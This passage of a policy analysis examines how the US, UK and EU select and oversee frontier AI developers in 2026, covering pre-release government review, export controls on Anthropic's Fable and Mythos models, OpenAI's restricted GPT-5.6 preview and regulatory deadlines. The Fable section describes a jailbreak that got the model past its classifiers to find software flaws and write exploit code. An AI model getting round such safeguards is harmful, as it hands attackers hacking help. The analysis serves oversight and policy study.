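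The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition determines which models the promises apply to, but a company such as Samsung could sign without having a model that met it. The text doesn't explain how the two governments picked the companies they approached.

Each signatory of the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, taking advice from "trusted actors" including its home government where appropriate. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The September accord's four layers contain no promise to stop development or deployment, but they are more specific about who inside a company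 should check the controls, and they add a role for the board. Five of the accord's six signatories had already made the Seoul commitments, while Nvidia was not one of the original 16 companies to do so.

The Seoul text also assigns each developer to a "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so Mistral would consult France and Zhipu would consult China. Companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home government, again "as appropriate", but no government gained a right to test any company's models.

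### Britain's separate agreements

The British government also signed voluntary memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They cover much more than safety tests. OpenAI's, for example, includes sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute and exploring investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind's includes access to its scientific AI tools for British researchers.

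Broad agreements appeal to a country like Britain, which has few leading developers of its own but can offer a respected testing institute, a government customer and places to build. But when one agreement covers all of these, it is harder to tell why the government chose a company. A developer with an average model and £5 billion to spend on data centres might be more welcome than one with a dangerous model and no money, even though the institute ought to test the second model. There is no sign that this has happened, and all three companies are clearly at the frontier. The government would remove the doubt if it published criteria for just the testing part.

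### Open sign-up in the EU

The EU doesn't choose the companies that sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A company that develops general-purpose models joins by sending the European Commission a form signed by a senior executive. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies comply with the AI Act, after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to models with systemic risk.

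The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as small European firms little known outside the industry. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it could take their commitment into account when setting fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove by other means that it meets them, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. It can also expect more requests for information. Signing brings convenience and some legal certainty, but not secret briefings or early access to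 another company's model.

The table below compares nine developers' participation in four arrangements. A "no" for CAISI means NIST had not announced an agreement by May 2026.

| Developer | Seoul commitments, original list | EU code, first list | CAISI agreement | September accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
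| Meta | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part fully in all four. Participation by the other companies varied at least partly because of their own decisions, as with Meta in Europe and probably Microsoft at the White House, so a government that relies on volunteers doesn't fully control which developers it works with.

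### Selection criteria and the advantage of incumbents

Neither the US nor the British government appears to have published criteria for choosing the developers it works with. The Seoul commitments didn't include any either. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act defines which developers its duties apply to and the code is open to those developers. But these are conditions for eligibility, and the Commission never had to choose among eligible companies.

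Governments have good practical reasons to start with the few leading firms. These firms build the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities, so testing their models is likely to teach the government more. CAISI can also test only a limited number of models. At two evaluations a month, it would do 24 a year and could spend at most about $400,000 on each, even if they took up its whole $10 million budget. If each of the 12 developers that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 operations released three models a year, CAISI would have to leave a third of the 36 models untested. Models without safeguards also need careful handling, and it is easier to agree on secure procedures with five companies than with fifty.

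The charge of favouring incumbents is strongest where the partners help to write the rules. The accord's signatories plan to set standards together, and these may later become law. An independent board committee and an outside auditor cost Google almost nothing relative to its income. A start-up with 20 employees may have a board of three people, two of them founders, and would have to recruit new directors before it could comply. Its representatives weren't at the lunch, where they might have suggested a simpler rule for small companies. Companies that are left out can also lose customers, particularly when government contracts are at stake.

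Officials who can choose developers without giving reasons could also play political favourites. The evidence on this is mildly reassuring. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", yet Anthropic kept its agreement with CAISI, attended the August briefing and signed the accord. But Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world, so leaving it out would have made any of these arrangements look absurd. Hardly anybody would notice if officials ignored a small developer that had criticised them.

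The shortage of testers justifies limiting which developers get their models tested, but not which developers get information, because explaining the August framework to 50 companies takes little more work than explaining it to 10. Publishing its terms would take less work than either. CAISI could also publish a simple rule for its queue, such as offering an agreement to any developer whose model scores within a certain distance of the best result on a public cyber benchmark. The leading firms would still come first, but a newcomer would know what it had to do to join them, and officials would have to explain any decision to turn it away.

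## Pre-release review and the choice of early-access partners

Once a developer is working with the US government, the two have to settle how long officials get exclusive access to each new model and which customers get it next. Section 3(b) of the June order sets out a voluntary procedure for this. The procedure wasn't ready when Anthropic and OpenAI released powerful new models that same month, so officials improvised, using an export control in one case and a request in the other.

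### The steps in section 3(b)

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It wants to give the model to some banks and electricity companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 29 October. Under section 3(b), it can first ask the government whether this is a covered frontier model, which depends on the NSA's classified threshold. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the partners get it, from 1 September at the earliest. The developer and the government also choose the early-access partners together.

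The 30-day window for government access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", according to the White House text. Many reports describe the window differently. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for universities, puts it before public release, and Scientific American puts it before companies release their models "more widely". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, gives the correct order.

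In the example, the public gets the model 58 days after the government does. If the window ran before public release, the developer could release the model to everyone on 1 October. The common description is accurate only for a developer without early-access partners, because its first release is the public one.

The order sets no length for the early-access period, so the partners could have the model for a week or six months. It also doesn't specify what happens if government testers find a serious problem on day 29, or who decides if the developer wants to include a German bank and officials object. Since the procedure is voluntary, the developer could presumably go ahead in both cases. The developer could also offer the government five days instead of 30, because the order sets only a maximum.

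The order limits the purpose of early access. Partners should get it to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Section 2(c) separately directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A small hospital that no developer would consider as an early-access partner might therefore get a covered model through CISA.

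### The May draft

The draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May had the same structure but a longer window. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* obtained a copy that gave the government up to 90 days, and The Washington Times (2026) noticed that these, too, came before release to partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14. If a developer gave the government its model on 1 September for the full period, and its partners then had it for four weeks, the dates would be:

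| Window | Partners get the model | Public gets the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days (industry's request) | 15 September | 13 October |
| 30 days (signed order) | 1 October | 29 October |
| 90 days (May draft) | 30 November | 28 December |

A long government review window hurts defenders as well as the developer's sales. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones at hacking. If attackers can download a comparable model six months after the developer finishes its own, a 90-day window uses up half of that time before any bank has used the model to scan its software, while a 30-day window uses up a sixth. More time helps the government test thoroughly and repair its own systems, but the shorter window seems the better compromise.

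A developer could decline under either version, which limited the importance of the change. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, called the draft's review provision "conspicuously hands-off". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, considered the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry in an order that was otherwise largely the same.

BGR also noted that the draft had officials consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, through that director. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, still has only an advisory role in the framework, but in June he used a different law to restrict Anthropic's models.

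### How the government should handle the models

An unreleased frontier model would be very valuable to a thief. After the White House briefed companies on the August framework, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that the models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used them. The framework would also limit access by employees, presumably those of the government.

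These are sensible rules against theft by insiders. If 40 officials from five agencies can use a model and part of it turns up abroad, investigators need to know who opened it and when. But access logs help mainly after a leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release. This makes officials less likely to miss abilities that appear late in training and lets them test the safeguards that customers will face. But developers then have little time to fix problems, and they won't welcome bad results if they have already scheduled the launch.

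It was unclear in August whether foreign governments could be early-access partners under the framework, and Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question in October. The British government would have an obvious interest, since its AI Security Institute already tests American models.

### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block conversations that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, the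 AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

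The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says their prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check the claim.

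Officials gave more than one reason for the controls. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who had earlier told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. Both reasons may be real, but they call for different remedies. A company can fix a jailbreak by training a better classifier, but it has to wait for the government to secure government networks.

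Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave his account to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. That is a little hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Perhaps CAISI was more worried on 12 June than after two weeks of tests, or perhaps Lutnick thought that even strong safeguards weren't enough.

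The government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Glasswing had by then grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*, so the annex left out many defenders Anthropic had already accepted. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Anthropic was still discussing with officials how to restore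 Mythos 5 to the remaining US and foreign partners.

To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to let officials test the safeguards, and to assign its own technical staff and computing power to the work. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in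 June, but only if the government had accepted it too.

### Who approved GPT-5.6's first customers

On Wednesday 24 June, less than two weeks after the first letter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. It calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

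The best evidence about who approved the customers is a memo that Altman sent to staff the next day. According to The Information, which first reported the story, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published with the model on 26 June, is less explicit. It refers to "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which, taken alone, could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and only told officials about them.

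OpenAI's executives told reporters that day that the company had sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, a WIRED story. They couldn't share details of how the White House was deciding. So OpenAI proposed the customers and the government approved them, but it isn't public which official made the final decision, what the criteria were or whether anybody was turned down. Lutnick was involved at least in the decision to release the model. He spoke to Altman on the Wednesday and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios.

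Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that "around 20 companies" had access at first. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports 20 partners, some of whom would get the model through Amazon's Bedrock platform. OpenAI expected to add more partners the following week, including some outside the United States.

GPT-5.6 came in three versions, all restricted during the preview. Sol, the strongest, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the ExploitBench hacking test. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but didn't produce a complete, working attack. Terra, the middle version, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Restricting Terra therefore seems hard to justify on general capability, although OpenAI reported strong improvements in hacking for all three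 versions.

During the preview, CAISI tested the models further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the company announced the date that night. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers.

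This was quite different from the procedure in section 3(b) of the order, in which the government goes first. Officials had seen what the models could do before the preview, but much of the testing took place while private companies were already using them. Early access under the order is also meant to serve the security of critical infrastructure, but outsiders can't tell whether the 20 companies served that purpose without knowing their names. OpenAI said the framework didn't exist yet and that it was helping to develop a "repeatable process" for later models.

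### The companies' own early-access programmes

Both companies had been choosing early users for months without the government. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to its Glasswing partners, so other customers had only older models in April. OpenAI varied the safeguards instead. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site relying on The Decoder, describes three tiers in May that built on Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme OpenAI had introduced in February. The public got a model with standard restrictions, people doing defensive security work could get one with relaxed filters, and the top tier was a special version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Days earlier, Altman had dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing".

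With Fable and Mythos, Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's design by letting everyone use the model but only selected defenders use it with fewer safeguards. At the government's request, OpenAI then adopted something like Anthropic's April design, in which outsiders got no version of the new model.

| Arrangement | Who chose the users | Early users | What everyone else could use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
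| Mythos Preview, from April | Anthropic | Launch partners and organisations that maintain critical software | Older Claude models |
| OpenAI's cyber tiers, by May | OpenAI | People and organisations doing defensive security work | The same generation of model with standard restrictions |
| Mythos 5, from 9 June | Anthropic, deploying it in collaboration with the US government | Existing Glasswing partners | Fable 5, until 12 June |
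| Mythos 5, from 26 June | Commerce Department | Over 100 US companies and agencies | Older Claude models, then Fable 5 from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 preview, from 26 June | OpenAI proposed, the government approved | About 20 companies at first | Older OpenAI models |

Tiered access seems better for defenders as long as the safeguards work. A small, little-known software company can still use the public version to check its code, although the filters will sometimes interfere. If the safeguards fail, so do the tiers, because a good jailbreak in effect gives an attacker top-tier access. This is why officials took the Amazon report so seriously, and why it mattered whether the jailbreak unlocked anything beyond what weaker models could do.

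The government may also have information about potential partners that companies lack, such as intelligence that a foreign service has infiltrated a certain supplier. A developer knows more about which organisations maintain widely used software and have the staff to act on a list of 500 flaws. Joint selection therefore makes sense, but a process in which developers submit names and receive unexplained feedback uses only part of what each side knows.

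### Whether this amounts to licensing

Section 3(b) doesn't create a licence, meaning permission that somebody must get before doing something, usually with penalties for going ahead without it. A developer can skip the procedure, and under section 3(c) "nothing in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models.

Section 3(c) is narrower than it sounds, however. It is a rule for interpreting section 3 and doesn't forbid officials to restrict models under other laws. Section 5 of the order preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on export law, so it didn't contradict section 3(c), even though it did roughly what a reader of that section would have thought the administration had ruled out.

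In Fable's case, "licence" is meant literally. The letter told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting the model or making it available to foreigners in the United States. A week later, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to Lutnick, described this as a licence requirement on "the public distribution" of a frontier model. Legally, the requirement covered only foreign users, but Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by cutting off everyone, and used export controls to get that result. The official's remark about keeping the model "locked down" supports this. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible.

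The legal basis for this is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client note, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give that concern some factual basis. But it describes a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds, covering every foreign person whether in Canada or China, as "without precedent".

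The harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, they send a prompt and get an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS didn't already have it.

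Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases the technology, since the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay expects the government to reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But in a similar case, the deemed export rule leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

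The government's legal argument was strongest for the few foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights. They have the technology itself, and according to the essay, giving them access probably is a release. The argument was weakest for the millions of customers who lost the model. One of them, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

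GPT-5.6 is a less clear case, because no law or letter required OpenAI to hold it back. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also presented the preview as a voluntary response to a request. It added that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders.

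The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. If the government was approving access customer by customer, it was granting permission of some kind, even if OpenAI had no legal duty to ask for it. The request also came when Anthropic's best models had been offline for almost two weeks, and OpenAI must have known that Lutnick could send it the same letter. He could have done so quickly, since Kessler told Congress that such letters don't need the interagency sign-off that licence applications do.

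Kessler came close to making the threat explicit. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward if cooperation was voluntary. Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who ignored the procedure in the June order, and that companies now knew this. This is the best evidence for the licensing claim, because the official in charge of export controls linked them directly to the voluntary procedure.

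Several critics have called the arrangement a form of licensing. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School calls it "backdoor" licensing, and Conner's title uses the term "de facto". Anthropic, by contrast, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute, through a transparent process and on technical grounds. It therefore objected mainly to how officials used the power in the June directive.

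The government's power in June was closer to a veto than a licensing regime. It could use that veto at any time, before or after a release, against the few companies it was watching. Under a licensing regime, such as the one for new medicines, a company knows what evidence it needs, who will decide, and that it can't sell the product until they do. An AI developer that the government hasn't contacted can release its model without waiting for a decision. For the companies being watched, the veto may be worse than a licence, because a licence holder at least knows that its product may stay on the market. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and lost the model three days after it.

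The two cases also suggest that a company fares worse if it refuses a government request. According to the official, Anthropic wouldn't pause its release and had to withdraw two models. OpenAI agreed to a limited preview and had its full release in 13 days. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since the Amazon report concerned only one of them, but the next developer to get such a request will surely have noticed the difference.

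How much officials can pressure developers depends largely on whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, which is unresolved. If courts decide it doesn't, BIS loses its main tool against closed models, and developers could decline the 30-day review without much fear. If courts decide it does, or Congress passes the remote access bill, a Commerce Secretary could restrict almost any American model that foreigners use online, and developers would have little real choice about the review even though it is formally voluntary.

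## Deadlines and how they have been met

Officials improvised in June 2026 partly because the procedure for reviewing new models wasn't due until 1 August. The White House says it met that deadline. How much such a claim means depends on what officials had to produce, who could check it and what would have happened if they had been late.

### Rules, orders and pledges

A US agency normally makes a binding rule through a process called notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, with its reasons and the law it relies on, and anybody can send comments. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. A company that breaks the rule can face penalties, but it can also ask a court to strike the rule down, for example because the agency ignored good evidence. A later administration usually has to go through the same steps to repeal the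 rule.

The whole rulemaking process often takes more than a year. An agency in a hurry can sometimes issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The government's list of planned rules can mislead readers because it counts a rule as "completed" even if the agency withdrew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*.

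An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials. It can set deadlines of a few weeks and needs no public comment, but the next president can revoke it in a day. A framework under such an order doesn't bind companies unless another law makes it binding. Nobody can sue to enforce the June order, so if the Treasury misses a deadline, it answers mainly to the president.

A deadline in a company's voluntary pledge is even weaker. The company can postpone it, and mostly risks bad publicity or perhaps a complaint that it misled customers or investors.

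### The reporting rule that never became final

The October 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's export-control office, BIS, issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

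BIS also sought regular reports from developers, through notice and comment. The proposed rule, published on 11 September 2024, gave the public until 11 October to respond (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have had to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer qualified would still have had to send seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed.

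Officials would have learned of a new model much earlier under the 2024 rule than under the June order, which may first show them a model when it is nearly ready for release. A developer planning to start a large training run in May 2025, for example, would have told BIS in its report for the last quarter of 2024. However, officials would have received only reports and test results under the 2024 rule, without access to the model.

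BIS never finalized the rule. It took 317 days after Biden's order to propose it, and President Trump revoked the order 101 days after the comment period closed. A final rule would probably have survived the revocation, because its legal authority came from the Defense Production Act. But the new administration could have stopped enforcing the rule while working to repeal it, so finishing a few months earlier might not have made much difference.

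### The June order's tasks

The White House gave officials 30 days, until 2 July, for most of the order's cyber-defence tasks. They had 60 days, until 1 August, for the frontier model framework and a hiring task.

CISA (2026) acted first, issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June. The directive requires federal agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them put off less urgent ones. Inside Privacy, a law blog, reports that CISA linked the directive to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and leaves less time to fix them. CISA had presumably started on the directive before Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order also told CISA to expand its AI-enabled defence programmes and help small hospitals, banks and utilities get security tools. There is less evidence that CISA has done either. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a 29 July alert from the law firm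 K&L Gates, still advised clients to watch for further directives under the order.

The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, was also due on 2 July. The administration announced it on 14 July, 12 days late, but it may have been working before then, since the White House (2026) said in the launch statement that it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws. Gold Eagle relies partly on an existing system, passing selected reports to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020 for telling software makers about flaws in their products.

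Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the clearinghouse's launch as fulfilling Trump's order. But two weeks later, according to K&L Gates, the administration still hadn't explained how a company could take part or how officials would protect the information it sent them. The main law that shields companies from liability for sharing such information was due to expire on 30 September. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said that the government's promises were overblown, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

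Other tasks are almost impossible to check because the order required no public report on them. It directed the Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War to "prioritize" cyber defence by taking "appropriate and expeditious action", which a single memo might satisfy. It also directed the White House budget office to look for grant money for AI tools that detect software flaws, and the government's personnel office to expand a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists.

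The framework was due on Saturday, 1 August. On Monday, 3 August, a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. But after the briefing on 4 August, it was unclear whether the text was completely final, and participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The article adds that the White House had put no single department or official in charge.

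Officials probably had a complete text of the framework by 1 August. The NSA's classified benchmark was due the same day, but whether it was ready is less clear, because the official confirmed only the framework. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

A deadline is easier to meet when outsiders can't inspect the result. The same administration did worse on a December 2025 order aimed at state AI laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that agencies had three tasks due on 11 March and had not completed or announced any of them by 24 April. The Federal Trade Commission had to explain how consumer protection law applies to AI models. The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and set conditions tying broadband money to state AI rules. States could challenge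 such policies in court, and Axios points out that the agencies needed novel policies that would survive those challenges. The August framework did not have to survive a court challenge, and that seems to explain the difference better than greater effort does.

### The accord's dates

The September accord originally had no dates. Its six signatories, which include xAI's parent company SpaceX, agreed on deadlines at a 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and an independent committee of its board should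 have met to review compliance.

The board meeting deadline is worded more weakly than the rest. The companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by that date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The dates fall in a slightly odd order. An auditor who starts work in early January may have no minimum standards to check against until the end of the month, when the company adopts standards it wrote itself. The board committee could review those standards on 30 January, a day after their adoption and before the auditor has found anything. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, although their findings would be the first real evidence of whether the controls work.

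Some of the companies already have large safety teams, so they may need to do little to meet the December deadline. Still, having a deadline is much better than having none, because on 1 January a journalist can ask all six companies who their auditors are, and a company that can't answer will look bad.

### The EU and the states

The EU set its deadlines in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 and applied immediately to new models, but the European Commission could not enforce them or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the EU market when the duties began into compliance.

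The EU missed its own deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice and published it on 10 July, which left developers about three weeks to study it before their duties began. The duties still began on schedule because statute fixed their start date.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, about three months after Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The first review of its definitions is due on 1 January 2027. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect that same day, just over a year after Governor Hochul signed the original version, and the state can revisit the definitions through its annual reports. Illinois laws from the spring session normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so SB 315 would start on the same date as New York's law.

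The table brings these dates together, as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Legal force | Date | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order: make developers report | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | 28 January 2024 | Mandatory survey issued two days early |
| Quarterly reporting rule | Binding only if made final | Proposed 11 September 2024; comments until 11 October | Never made final |
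| December 2025 order: three tasks on state AI laws | Instruction to agencies | 11 March 2026 | Not completed or announced by 24 April |
| June order: CISA directives and guidance | Directives bind civilian federal agencies | 2 July 2026 | One directive on 10 June; the rest unclear |
| June order: clearinghouse | Voluntary for companies | 2 July 2026 | Announced 14 July |
| June order: military and national security systems, grant review | Instruction to agencies | 2 July 2026 | Unclear |
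| June order: cybersecurity hiring | Instruction to an agency | 1 August 2026 | Unclear |
| June order: classified benchmark | Instruction to agencies | 1 August 2026 | Unclear |
| June order: framework for early access | Voluntary for companies | 1 August 2026 | Reported finished on time; unpublished |
| September accord: safety team, auditor, roadmap | Voluntary pledge | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
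| September accord: minimum standards, board review | Voluntary pledge | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding law | 2 August 2025; older models 2 August 2027 | In force for newer models |
| EU enforcement of those duties | Binding law | 2 August 2026 | Powers in force |
| California SB 53 | Binding law | 1 January 2026; first review due 1 January 2027 | In force; review not yet due |
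| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding law | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding law | 1 January 2027 under the state's usual rule | Not yet in force |

### Speed and the pace of releases

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. The June order allowed 60 days to design a framework, about as long as the gap between these two models, which are among the company's strongest. BIS took 317 days to propose its rule, about five times as long.

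The AI Security Institute's estimate from February gives another way to compare. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows during a process by this factor:

growth = 2^(length of the process in months ÷ 4.7)

The tasks get about a third longer in 60 days, 4.6 times as long in 317 days, and about 34 times as long in the two years between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. These figures may be too low, since Mythos improved faster than this trend.

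A slow rulemaking process does the most harm when the rule depends on a particular level of capability. A rule that relied on the hacking tests of early 2024 would have been useless by the time BIS finished it. A duty to assess a model's risks and report serious incidents stays useful much longer, because it applies to whatever the developer builds next. The EU's long timetable is therefore a bigger problem for its compute threshold than for these duties.

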